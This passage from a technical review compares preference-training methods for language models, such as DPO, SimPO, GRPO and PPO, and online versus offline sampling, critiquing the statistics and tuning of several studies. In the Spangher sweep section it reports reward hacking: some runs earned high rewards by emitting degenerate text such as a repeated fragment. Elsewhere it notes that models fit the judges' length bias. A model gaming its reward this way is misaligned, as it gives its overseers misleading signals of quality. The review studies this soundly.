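### Why pointwise losses might do worse

The proposed explanation is about the average score that a model gives to all the responses to one prompt. Suppose the chosen response scores 3, the rejected one scores 1, and β is 1. The pairwise loss is $-\log\sigma(2)=0.13$, and the pointwise loss is $-\log\sigma(3)-\log\sigma(-1)=1.36$. If both scores fall by 2, to 1 and −1, the pairwise loss is still 0.13, but the pointwise loss drops to 0.63 even though the model has learned nothing new about which response is better.

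A pointwise loss therefore pushes the model to adjust its average score on each prompt, while a pairwise loss is unaffected by such a shift. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this adjustment uses up some of the model's capacity. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity left over that this does no harm. On a very hard task, the model can't learn much from the difficult pairs with either type of loss. The two types should therefore perform differently only on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

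The researchers tested this explanation with tiny neural networks of one to eight hidden units. When average quality did not differ between prompts in the artificial data, all the losses were equally accurate. When the researchers added such differences, pairwise losses did better with three hidden units, and the gap closed once the networks had more than four. Pointwise training also removed more of the difference between prompts, as it should if the explanation is correct. In the language models, scores varied more between prompts after pairwise training than after pointwise training at 8B, but the 3B results were mixed.

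The toy experiment makes the mechanism believable, but it is weaker evidence that this mechanism caused the gap in the 8B model, because the researchers have no independent measure of difficulty. If the two types of loss tie, they can say the task was too easy or too hard, so a tie could never refute the explanation. A stronger test would remove the differences between prompts from a real preference dataset and check whether the gap disappears there too.

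### Summaries that seven methods write equally well

The TL;DR results show that a large table can easily suggest a ranking that isn't real. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with each loss and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with reference summaries on 500 prompts.

| Loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| APO-Zero | 92.6% |
| NCA | 91.8% |
| SimPO | 91.6% |
| IPO | 91.4% |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4% |
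| DPO | 91.2% |
| ORPO | 90.2% |
| ASFT | 87.2% |

Seven methods score between 90.2% (ORPO) and 92.6% (APO-Zero). With 500 prompts, the 95% intervals for these two are ±2.6 and ±2.3 points. If the two results were independent, the difference between them would be 2.4 ± 3.5 points. A paired analysis with a correlation of 0.5 would narrow this to about 2.4 ± 2.5, which still includes zero. Because this comparison takes the highest and lowest of seven methods, the paired interval also needs correcting for the 21 possible pairs, which widens it to about ±3.8.

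ASFT is probably worse than the best methods, since it trails APO-Zero by 5.4 ± 3.7 points before any correction, but it can't be distinguished from ORPO. More prompts or a stronger opponent would make the methods easier to rank. When every method beats the reference about nine times in ten, most prompts provide no information about which method is better. Comparing the methods' summaries directly would use the same 500 prompts more efficiently.

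### Shared settings on school mathematics

Li keeps the training code, optimiser, data and learning rate the same and changes only the method. The study reports about 240 training runs, which took only about 235 GPU-hours. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, and the main measure was accuracy on 1,319 test problems. However, SFT used the dataset's own solutions, so it differed from the contrastive methods in its data as well as its loss.

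The table gives accuracy in per cent under strict scoring, which accepts an answer only if it is in the required format. SGRPO is a version of GRPO with a token-level loss, four sampled answers per problem and no KL penalty.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
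| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | Not reported | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | Not run | Not run |

SGRPO's 8.9-point lead over DPO at 1.5B is too large to be noise on this test. Each figure averages three runs, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and sampling error on the difference is roughly ±4. The comparison is less informative about preference training, because it used no human preferences and no reward model fitted to them. SGRPO also learned from new answers throughout training, while DPO had a fixed set of pairs, and SGRPO took about eight times as many GPU-hours.

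SGRPO, an online method, beat all the offline methods at 1.5B, but it was slightly behind DPO at 0.5B, and nobody knows whether its lead would persist at 3B or 7B. Two other versions of GRPO, GSPO and CISPO, did far worse at 1.5B, reaching 39.6% and 5.2% after one epoch. CISPO was unusable, with 73% to 85% of its updates clipped and invalid KL values, which points to a faulty setup.

On MATH, a harder test, SGRPO's lead disappeared. Five of the methods scored between 26.5% and 27.0% at 1.5B, and the 95% interval for each score is about ±1.2 points, so these scores are too close to rank the methods. Li nevertheless describes their order as an inversion of the GSM8K ranking.

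#### Twenty versions of DPO

In a second experiment, Li trained the 1.5B model five times with DPO and five times with each of 19 other losses. None of the 19 was significantly better than DPO after Bonferroni correction, and SimPO was significantly worse, scoring 38.2% against DPO's 49.8%. Li concludes that changing the loss makes a difference of about one percentage point and that developers can safely use ordinary DPO.

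The test was too weak to establish the estimate behind this advice, though the advice may be sensible. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was typically a little over 2 points, so the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points. That difference must reach about 6 points to pass the corrected significance threshold. ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, and another variant, DPOP, averaged 3.9 more. Either lead could be due to chance, or it could be a real gain that five runs were too few to confirm. The paper is wrong to claim that its design could reliably detect a one-point difference.

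ORPO's loss includes imitation of the chosen answer, and plain SFT was the best offline method at this size. ORPO may therefore rank first because imitation works well on this particular task, and the odds ratio may have little to do with it.

It is also unclear what the five runs varied. Li found that the program did not pass the random seed to the component that orders the training data, so supposedly separate runs were often identical. For 12 of the 20 losses, all five seeds had exactly the same final training loss. Yet the reported accuracy varies across seeds for all 12, and the paper does not explain why. When Li repeated the five main offline methods at 1.5B with working seeds, SFT stayed first and SimPO last, but DPO's accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%. Li reports no such correction for the 7B runs, so each of those results amounts to a single run.

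#### SimPO with another method's β

SimPO's poor results at small model sizes are probably due more to its settings than to its loss. Li used β = 0.1 for all the main contrastive methods and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, at least 20 times as high. Li says that the variants used their published default settings, but this is not true of SimPO, whose default β is 2.0 even in PyTorch's implementation.

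SimPO's loss assigns a pair a preference probability of one half when the chosen response leads by $\gamma/\beta$ in average log-probability per token. With γ = 0.5, that lead is 0.25 at β = 2 and 5 at β = 0.1. A lead of 5 would require the chosen response's tokens to be about 150 times as probable as the rejected one's, on a geometric average, and no ordinary pair of answers comes near this. With β = 0.1, the loss therefore weights all pairs almost equally, including those the model already orders correctly. As the lead grows from 0 to 1, the weight falls from 0.62 to 0.18 with β = 2, but only to 0.60 with β = 0.1.

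Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method separately in their maths experiments, which used the same model family. SimPO worked best with β = 20, 200 times Li's value, while DPO's best value at 7B was 0.1. Li's β of 0.1 was thus about right for DPO but far too low for SimPO. Even 20 may be too low, since it was the largest value tried.

#### The reversal at 7 billion parameters

The preprint's most striking claim is that SimPO rises from worst at small sizes to best at 7B. Li trained all parameters of the smaller models but used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, for the 7B models. LoRA made little difference in a check at 3B, so Li attributes the reversal to model size. That check could not rule out an effect of LoRA at 7B, where full training was too expensive.

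Answer format is a simpler explanation for much of it. The evaluation also recorded a flexible score, which accepts an answer in other formats:

| Method, 7B | Strict scoring | Flexible scoring |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |

With flexible scoring, SimPO drops from first to fourth of five, and DPO leads it by 4 points. SimPO may score higher under strict scoring because its model wrote other numbers after a correctly formatted answer, which could make flexible extraction pick the wrong number. Its 2-point lead over DPO under strict scoring is within sampling error. SFT's reversal, from the best offline method at 1.5B to the worst at 7B, holds under both scoring rules.

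Format matters even more at 3B. The starting model scored 10.7% under strict scoring but 62.9% under flexible scoring. After training, the flexible scores were 44.3% for SFT, 42.9% for DPO and 40.6% for SimPO. All three methods lowered the flexible score by about 20 points, although SFT and DPO appear to improve the model under strict scoring. Li is right that small-scale rankings may not predict results at 7B, but these rankings would be a poor guide to choosing a method at any size, because all three methods made the model worse.

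### Seventeen algorithms on a small model

Spangher and colleagues ran the largest of the three sweeps, with more than 3,500 training runs. It was the only one to include a broad range of reward-based methods with a learned reward model. They started from 2-billion-parameter Gemma models already trained on the task, which was either TL;DR summarisation or Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. A 2-billion-parameter reward model supplied the reward for both tasks. For summarisation, they also tried a reward that combined ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, with a length penalty.

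For each algorithm, the team searched over three learning rates, three strengths of the KL penalty and three values of one further setting, chosen after discussions with the methods' inventors. The team picked the best runs by ROUGE and reward, then used a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to compare these runs' responses with those of the SFT model on 200 prompts. The table shows some of the win rates.

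| Algorithm | Family | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Reward-based | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | Reward-based | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, online | Contrastive | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | Contrastive | 69% | 51% |
| Imitating the best of several samples | Sampling | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | Reward-based | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | Reward-based | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | Contrastive | 57% | 59% |
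| SLiC | Contrastive | 48% | 52% |
| Deep Q-networks | Reward-based | 35% | 42% |

Neither family is better overall. On summaries, reward-based algorithms range from 35% to 75% and contrastive ones from 48% to 69%. The paper lists GRPO, REINFORCE, DPO, IPO and imitation of the best sample as the top performers, although IPO barely beat the SFT model in dialogue. PPO was about 10 points behind DPO on both tasks. Ahmadian and colleagues also found that simpler reward-based algorithms beat PPO, which independently supports this part of the ranking.

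DPO ranked high in the sweep, but the team's version collected new preferences during training, so it did not have the usual disadvantage of a fixed dataset. Its tie with REINFORCE is therefore evidence about two ways of learning from new feedback. It does not contradict Li's finding that an online method beat offline DPO, because the sweep did not include offline DPO.

The differences at the top are also too small to interpret. With 200 prompts, GRPO's lead over DPO on summaries is 6 ± 9 points. PPO's deficit is 11 ± 9 points on summaries and about the same in dialogue, so it is more likely to be real. The researchers also estimated that the judge was right only 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a model that was better on every prompt would win only 70% of comparisons. GRPO won 75%, which could be sampling error but more likely means that the judge is more accurate when one response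 is clearly better.

Some runs scored well on reward while producing bad text. The paper prints a "summary" that is just the fragment "increa" repeated until the response ends. The team warns that some algorithms reached artificially high rewards this way, which is a reason to trust the win rates more than the reward curves. It is also a reason to worry about selecting runs by reward, since a better policy with a lower reward might never have reached the judge.

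### Identical settings or equal tuning

A fair comparison can mean giving every method the same settings, or giving every method the same opportunity for tuning. Li's study is closer to the first, and the other two sweeps are closer to the second.

β has a different role in each loss, so comparing losses at identical settings does not leave the loss as the only difference. In the sweep by Gorbatovski and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, the best β ranged from 0.0003 for NCA and Cal-DPO to 1.0 for SimPO, a factor of more than 3,000. If they had fixed β at 0.1, they would have tested ASFT at its best value and DPO at 33 times its best value. This could easily have hidden the fact that ASFT was the weakest of the eight losses after tuning.

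Using the same settings for every loss shows what happens if a developer replaces one loss with another and changes nothing else. Li argues that using defaults reflects normal practice and that tuning 20 variants would take too many runs. Both points are reasonable, but they support comparing methods at their own recommended settings, which for SimPO would have meant a much higher β. They don't support Li's further claim that tuning would be unlikely to change the conclusion, since tuning β alone improved ASFT by 43 points in one of the other sweeps.

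Equal tuning is the better standard for deciding which method can produce the best model, but giving each method the same number of trials does not guarantee equal tuning. Spangher and colleagues varied PPO's learning rate, KL penalty and sampling temperature. They left out batch size and advantage normalisation, which Xu and colleagues had found could turn a failing PPO run into a strong one. For GRPO, they replaced sampling temperature with the number of responses per group, which directly affects the quality of GRPO's baseline. The two searches were the same size, but PPO has more settings that can go wrong, so its search covered a smaller share of the settings that matter.

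Most of the best runs in that sweep used a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the lowest in the planned search, so an even lower rate may work better. Some of the best runs used $5\times10^{-7}$, which the description of the search does not list. DPO's third setting was often best at zero. In the standard DPO loss, β = 0 would remove the training signal, so the setting must mean something different in this program, and a developer could not safely copy its value into another one.

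By Li's figures for the 1.5B model, one SGRPO run used about eight times as much compute as one DPO run. A team that gives each method ten trials therefore uses most of its compute on SGRPO, while a team that gives each method the same compute can tune DPO much more thoroughly. Equal compute is closer to the choice a developer with a limited budget faces, and equal trials are more useful to a large laboratory that cares mainly about the final model.

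Gorbatovski and colleagues found that, for each loss, quality depended on the ratio of learning rate to β in much the same way at 3B and 8B. A developer could therefore save compute by finding a promising range of settings on the smaller model and searching only that range on the larger one. Small models are less reliable for choosing the loss itself, since the eight losses scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 at 3B, but the two types of loss differed by five points at 8B.

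## Experiments that change one ingredient at a time

Reward-based methods usually did better in the head-to-head experiments, but this could be due to their fresh responses, their separate reward model or their policy-gradient loss. Even Li's comparison of GRPO with DPO changed both the loss and the source of the responses. Several teams have tried to separate the three factors by changing one and keeping the others as similar as possible.

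Most of these experiments vary how responses are sampled. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) and *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compare the same contrastive losses on a fixed set of responses and on responses freshly sampled from the model during training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also tests settings between these two and includes GRPO. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) varies how fresh the responses are for PPO and other methods that already use a reward model.

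Two teams studied the other ingredients. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared explicit reward models with DPO's implicit reward. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined how closely GRPO resembles DPO.

The grid below sorts these experiments by loss and by when the policy generated the training responses. Periodic training, which lies between offline and online, collects a new batch every few updates or once per round. Imitation raises the probability of good responses without directly lowering that of bad ones. It has its own row because two of the teams also tested it.

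| Loss | Offline | Periodic | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Tang and colleagues: IPO; Guo and colleagues: DPO, IPO, SLiC; Lanchantin and colleagues: DPO | Lanchantin and colleagues: DPO; Lin and colleagues: iterative DPO | Tang and colleagues: IPO; Guo and colleagues: DPO, IPO, SLiC; Lanchantin and colleagues: DPO |
| Policy gradient | Ethayarajh and colleagues: PPO-style loss | Tajwar and colleagues: PPO, REINFORCE | Tajwar and colleagues: PPO, REINFORCE; Guo and colleagues: RLHF; Lanchantin and colleagues: GRPO; Wu and colleagues: GRPO |
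| Imitation | Tang and colleagues: better of two samples | Tajwar and colleagues: samples filtered or weighted by reward | Tang and colleagues and Tajwar and colleagues: the same methods on fresh samples |

Comparing experiments along a row of the grid isolates the effect of freshness only if the same labeller judges all the responses. In some of these experiments the labeller also changed, which the grid does not show. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, treats the choice of labeller as a separate design decision.

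### The same loss on fixed and fresh responses

Tang and colleagues simulated human preferences as Gao and colleagues had. For each of four datasets (summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena), a "gold" preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled every pair. Offline IPO then trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. For online IPO, a preference model of the same size as the policy learned from those pairs and then labelled two new responses to each prompt. The gold model compared the trained policies' responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong fixed policy.

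Online training generally had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. Its lead was largest for summaries and helpfulness. The offline results pooled runs with three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths, while online training used a single configuration, so a larger search cannot explain its lead. However, earlier work had tuned that configuration extensively on summaries. The evaluation also used training prompts, so it does not show how large the gap would be on new ones.

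The small preference model had learned from the same pairs as the offline policy, so Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for why using it on fresh responses should help.

Online training might outperform offline training because it covers a wider range of responses. To test this, the team saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline, in random order. Training on them in their original order would have reproduced the online run almost exactly. The shuffled pairs produced a policy little better than one trained on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to online training.

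The shuffling test is the most informative in the paper because the shuffled data contains the same responses and labels from the same preference model. A wider range of responses and a reward model's labels were therefore not enough on most of the datasets. The shuffled run lacked the right timing, since the policy no longer saw each pair when it was likely to write such responses. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the timing did not need to be exact.

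Offline training might do worse because the fixed datasets contain poor responses. To test this, the team had the final online policy write both responses in every pair and the gold model label them. Offline training on this data improved only slightly on the SFT model, even though a much better policy had written the responses.

A likely reason is that the SFT model rarely writes anything like these responses. If two responses together have 0.1% of the policy's probability, moving all of it to the better one changes only 0.1% of what the policy writes. Any larger benefit depends on how the training generalises to other responses. In further tests that fit this explanation, offline training worked better when the SFT model had written at least one response in each pair than when both came from two later policies, even if one of those policies was clearly better than the other.

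A policy's own accuracy at classifying preference pairs does not explain why online policies wrote better responses than offline ones. The preference models ordered 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. But a policy's accuracy did not predict how well it wrote. Online policies ordered fewer than half of the fixed pairs correctly and still wrote better responses than the offline ones. The labeller's accuracy may still matter, because the team did not compare online runs that used more and less accurate preference models.

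The team replaced IPO, a contrastive loss, with plain imitation of the better response. Online training still did better than offline training, again except on Chatbot Arena. But with imitation, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so the timing of the data seems to matter more for a contrastive loss.

One possible reason is that a contrastive loss can let probability move to responses outside the data. In the IPO runs, the chosen responses in the original dataset became less likely over time, and the drop was largest in offline training. Fresh samples would show which responses had gained probability, so the next updates could correct the shift if those responses were bad.

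The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, these larger policies gained much more from the shuffled online data, so coverage may explain more of the gap in larger models. Even the 11-billion-parameter policy is small by current standards, and this trend could matter for models many times its size.

### Human judges and a stronger labeller

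Guo and colleagues found a large difference between offline and online training when people rated the results. They trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, with offline DPO, IPO and SLiC on pairs that people had labelled. In the online versions, the current policy wrote two responses to each prompt and a much larger model, PaLM 2-L, chose between them. The table shows how often raters preferred each version.

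| Loss and task | Online preferred | Offline preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, summaries | 63.7% | 7.7% | 28.6% |
| DPO, helpfulness | 58.6% | 20.2% | 21.2% |
| DPO, harmlessness | 60.3% | 3.8% | 35.9% |
| IPO, summaries | 64.8% | 3.7% | 31.5% |
| SLiC, summaries | 71.4% | 1.6% | 27.0% |

These percentages are consistent with samples of only 54 to 99 comparisons, but even with samples that small, chance is very unlikely to produce such large leads. The smallest lead is 38 points, for helpfulness, and its 95% interval with 99 comparisons would be about ±16 points. The choice of checkpoint does not explain the leads either, because the team selected the best checkpoint of each version for the DPO comparisons. On summaries, offline DPO began to get worse after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving.

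The labeller changed along with the sampling. PaLM 2-L may have given more consistent labels than the human annotators, and it was a larger model than the policy. Relabelling the fixed pairs with PaLM 2-L for offline DPO would have separated the effect of the labeller from that of the sampling.

A four-way comparison on summaries makes it less clear how much fresh responses help. Raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF (RLHF with labels from an AI model) 3%. The remaining 26% were ties. RLHF and RLAIF also train on fresh responses but did no better than offline DPO, so fresh responses alone did not produce online DPO's gain. The stronger labeller may have mattered, or the reinforcement learning runs may have been poor.

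### How fresh the responses need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta controlled the labeller much better, using the same one for every method and starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For chat, a public reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. For mathematics, a program checked the final answer, and DPO trained on one correct and one incorrect solution. Even offline DPO used responses from the starting model, although its data often comes from another model.

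The team then varied how many updates passed before the latest policy generated new responses. All scores in the table are percentages. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses for AlpacaEval 2, where scores are length-controlled, and GPT-4o judged those for Arena-Hard.

| Method | New responses | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
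| DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | Unstable | Unstable |
| DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO | Every 5 updates | Not reported | Not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO | Every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Switching from offline to online DPO raised scores by 5.0 points on Math500, 29.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard. Based on the paper's standard errors, the Math500 gain has a 95% interval of about ±4 points, and the gains on the two chat benchmarks are much larger than sampling error. Those standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

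In mathematics, DPO worked as well with new responses every 100 updates as with new responses at every update. The chat results were less consistent than the paper's description of similar performance suggests. With new responses every 10 updates, DPO recovered 95% of the online gain on AlpacaEval 2 but only 39% on Arena-Hard. Generating new responses every 5 updates raised the Arena-Hard figure to 95%. Periodic sampling is attractive because many machines can generate the responses in parallel while training continues.

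The chat comparison is cleaner than the mathematics one, where the periodic and online runs also replaced the reference model whenever they collected new responses, while offline DPO kept its original one. Some of the gain in mathematics may come from replacing the reference model. Doing so also helped keep online training stable, because with a fixed reference model the responses sometimes collapsed to a few words and accuracy fell.

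The large AlpacaEval gains also need some caution, because the online models probably learned to match the judges' preferences as well as to give better answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO scored 62.8% instead of 83.1%, still well above the 43.5% of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. On Arena-Hard, the larger model scored higher, 56.4 to 50.4. Responses also grew longer in the online chat runs. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's bias towards length, and they chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward to limit it.

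### When fresh responses matter less

Tajwar and colleagues asked what makes fresh sampling useful. They varied how many responses PPO collected at once, from 64 to 256, but always trained on 64 at a time and kept the reward model, data and loss the same. When PPO collected 64 responses, every update used responses from the current policy. When it collected 256, it made four updates before collecting more, so the later updates used slightly stale responses.

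The effect of fresher samples depended on how far the policy had to move from the reference model. In one artificial task, shorter responses earned more reward, so the reference model rarely wrote the best responses. PPO reached them sooner with fresher samples. In another task, the best length was the dataset's average, about 203, which the reference model already produced often. Fresher samples made no clear difference there. The benefit was greatest when the team also skewed the preference data towards very short responses, so that it overlapped little with the reference model's responses.

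This fits the coverage theorems, in which online methods need less coverage from the fixed data. It also helps explain why published results disagree. A developer making small corrections to an already good model may lose little by using offline data, while one who wants responses unlike the current ones probably needs fresh samples. Tajwar and colleagues argue that ordinary preference training is closer to the second case, because labellers tend to favour responses much longer than the typical one. In a test on general instructions with Pythia 1.4B, fresher samples again led to higher rewards for both REINFORCE and reward-weighted imitation.

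PPO seemed sensitive to a delay of a few updates here, while DPO in the Meta experiments often tolerated 10 or more. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, and the PPO plots partly measure speed of learning. A difference is plausible, though, because the DPO loss applies to any pair of responses, whatever their source, while a policy gradient requires either responses from the current policy or a correction. PPO's clipping provides such a correction, and PPO still performed well when it made eight updates on each response instead of one.

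Policy-gradient methods may also work with older data than people usually use. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao and colleagues (2026) recommend adapting the methods to such data by regularising the updates and deliberately shaping the data distribution. Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only on fresh responses, so their results cannot show whether it would lose as much performance as DPO on a fixed set of responses.

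Sampling can affect DPO even with unlimited data and a policy that can represent anything. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses DPO for arbitrary preferences, which may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, and proves that each sampling distribution has a unique DPO solution. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. No set of rewards can fit all three results. If all three responses appear equally often in the data and the reference model gives them equal probability, DPO scores them equally. If C is rare in the data, most comparisons are between A and B, and DPO scores A clearly above B.

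### The reward model as a labeller

A preference method cannot use newly generated responses until something labels them. DPO provides a possible labeller, since the trained policy's implicit reward can score any response. If the implicit reward were as accurate as an explicit reward model, developers could run iterative DPO without training one.

Lin and colleagues compared explicit reward models with implicit rewards, using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained both on the same preference pairs and measured how often each scored the preferred response higher. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward model ahead in 52.4% of the comparisons between runs. On pairs from other datasets, it was ahead in 95.2% of them. The implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average across five kinds of distribution shift, and 7% less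 accurate at worst.

Two further tests changed either the prompts or the responses. In one, the reward models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts came from the same dataset, but a different language model wrote the responses. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both tests, which agrees with what Swamy and colleagues found for held-out human choices.

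Iterative DPO creates both kinds of shift. The policy changes after each round, so its responses become less like those in the original dataset, and developers often add new prompts as well. A labeller that is reliable only on familiar pairs therefore becomes less accurate on the new pairs the method needs it to label.

Small drops in label accuracy matter because training depends on how much better than chance the labels are. If a labeller picks the right response 70% of the time and its errors are random, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 40 in every 100. At 67% the surplus is 34, so a drop of 3 percentage points removes 15% of the useful signal. At 63% the surplus is 26, a loss of 35%. Systematic errors do more damage, because each round trains the policy further towards them.

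Lin and colleagues then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma 2B with each labeller. Ordinary DPO had raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 5.9% to 10.1%. The two rounds raised it further, to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one. The difference of 2.7 points has an interval of about ±3.2 if the two scores were independent, so this result is only suggestive on its own, though it agrees with the accuracy tests.

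The implicit reward still helped a little, and *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* describes using it on its own to further improve a DPO-trained model. It is probably best as a low-effort option when no good reward model is available. Relying on it for long may be unwise, because Tang and colleagues found that none of their policies could rank its own samples significantly better than chance.

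These results do not show that a trained reward model is essential. Guo and colleagues used a prompted language model instead, and Meta's mathematics experiments used an answer checker. A reward model is also not enough without fresh responses, since Meta's offline and online DPO used the same labeller.

The source of the labels, however, strongly affects what the policy learns. When Guo and colleagues asked their labeller to prefer shorter responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. At Meta, training only on chat using online DPO and the public reward model lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

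### How similar the two losses are on fresh samples

With fresh samples and right-or-wrong rewards, the updates of GRPO and DPO are surprisingly close. Suppose the policy writes $K$ responses to a prompt, of which $m$ are correct and $n$ are wrong. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is $m/K$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{mn}/K$. GRPO's advantages are therefore $\sqrt{n/m}$ for correct responses and $-\sqrt{m/n}$ for wrong ones. Let $s(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the direction that makes a response more likely, and let $\bar s^{+}$ and $\bar s^{-}$ be its averages over the correct and the wrong responses. Ignoring clipping and any KL term, the GRPO update follows

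$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar s^{+}-\bar s^{-}\big)$$

For comparison, the DPO update on one pair follows

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)$$

The two updates differ only in a positive weight. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves this equivalence for complete responses with binary rewards.

The two methods' weights still differ. GRPO's weight depends on how often the policy succeeds. With 16 responses, it is 0.5 when eight are correct and 0.24 when only one is. DPO's weight shrinks as the policy's margin on a pair grows, so repeated passes over a fixed dataset may make the weights small. Training on fresh samples usually uses each pair only once, so this difference probably matters less there.

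GRPO most resembles DPO when it samples two responses per prompt. It then gives the better response an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however close their rewards are, so it uses only their order, as DPO does. RLOO also uses the size of the difference between the rewards.

Wu and colleagues tested GRPO with two responses per prompt, which researchers had assumed would be too noisy to work. It performed about as well as GRPO with 16 responses and cut training time by more than 70%. This shows that GRPO does not need an accurate estimate of the average reward. It does not directly show that DPO would do equally well, because the experiment changed the group size but kept the GRPO loss.

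*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends groups of two responses mainly for problems that the policy solves 30% to 70% of the time. If the policy succeeds in half its attempts, a pair has a 50% chance of containing one correct and one wrong response. If it succeeds in 10%, the chance falls to 18%, and the other pairs provide no training signal. A group of 16 would still contain both kinds of response 81% of the time.

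Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta compared the losses directly, using fresh responses and the same labels for both. Online DPO and GRPO were 0.6 points apart on Math500, well within sampling error. DPO led by 7.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, but GRPO led by 3.9 on Arena-Hard, so neither loss was better overall. The researchers also tried a DPO loss that paired every correct solution with every wrong one, and then added the GRPO loss to it. Neither change made a substantial difference in mathematics. They did not match the KL divergence of the two methods, so one policy may have moved further from the starting model than the other.

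Unlike imitation, contrastive and policy-gradient losses actively lower the probability of bad responses. Tajwar and colleagues found that this helped even in offline training, especially when good responses were unlikely under the reference model, and that the benefit added to that of fresh sampling. So the loss does matter, but DPO has this advantage as much as PPO does.

### What remains of the gap, and what to call online DPO

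Fresh sampling is the best-supported explanation for the gap between offline DPO and online reinforcement learning. It helped under both contrastive and policy-gradient losses, and it still helped when the labeller stayed the same. The explicit reward model matters mainly because it can label fresh responses, which a checker or a strong language model can also do. The choice between the two losses made little difference in the one direct comparison that held both the labels and the sampling fixed.

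That comparison used a single 8-billion-parameter model, so the loss could still matter in other settings. For instance, Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO remained well behind PPO on code. The gap may be entirely due to iterative DPO receiving new responses far less often than PPO did, but nobody has rerun that experiment with fully online DPO.

Online DPO is contrastive under the definition used here even when a reward model labels its data, because the reward model only picks the winning response and its score does not appear in the loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines the related term "direct alignment algorithms" more strictly, as methods that never train an intermediate reward model. That definition excludes online DPO with a trained reward model but includes the version in which a prompted language model picks the winner, even though both use the same loss.

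The distinction matters when comparing costs, because a developer using online DPO still has to generate responses throughout training and pay for something to judge them. A good result for online DPO therefore supports the contrastive loss, but it isn't evidence that a developer can skip the reward model and the sampling.

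## What developers of released models report

Many developers who publish their training recipes now use both contrastive and reward-based training, one after the other. Their reports are not controlled experiments, because developers mainly need a good model and have less reason to find out how much each method contributed. But the reports do show which methods developers chose when they had to pay for the compute, sometimes for models far larger than those in the academic comparisons.

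### From InstructGPT to Llama 3

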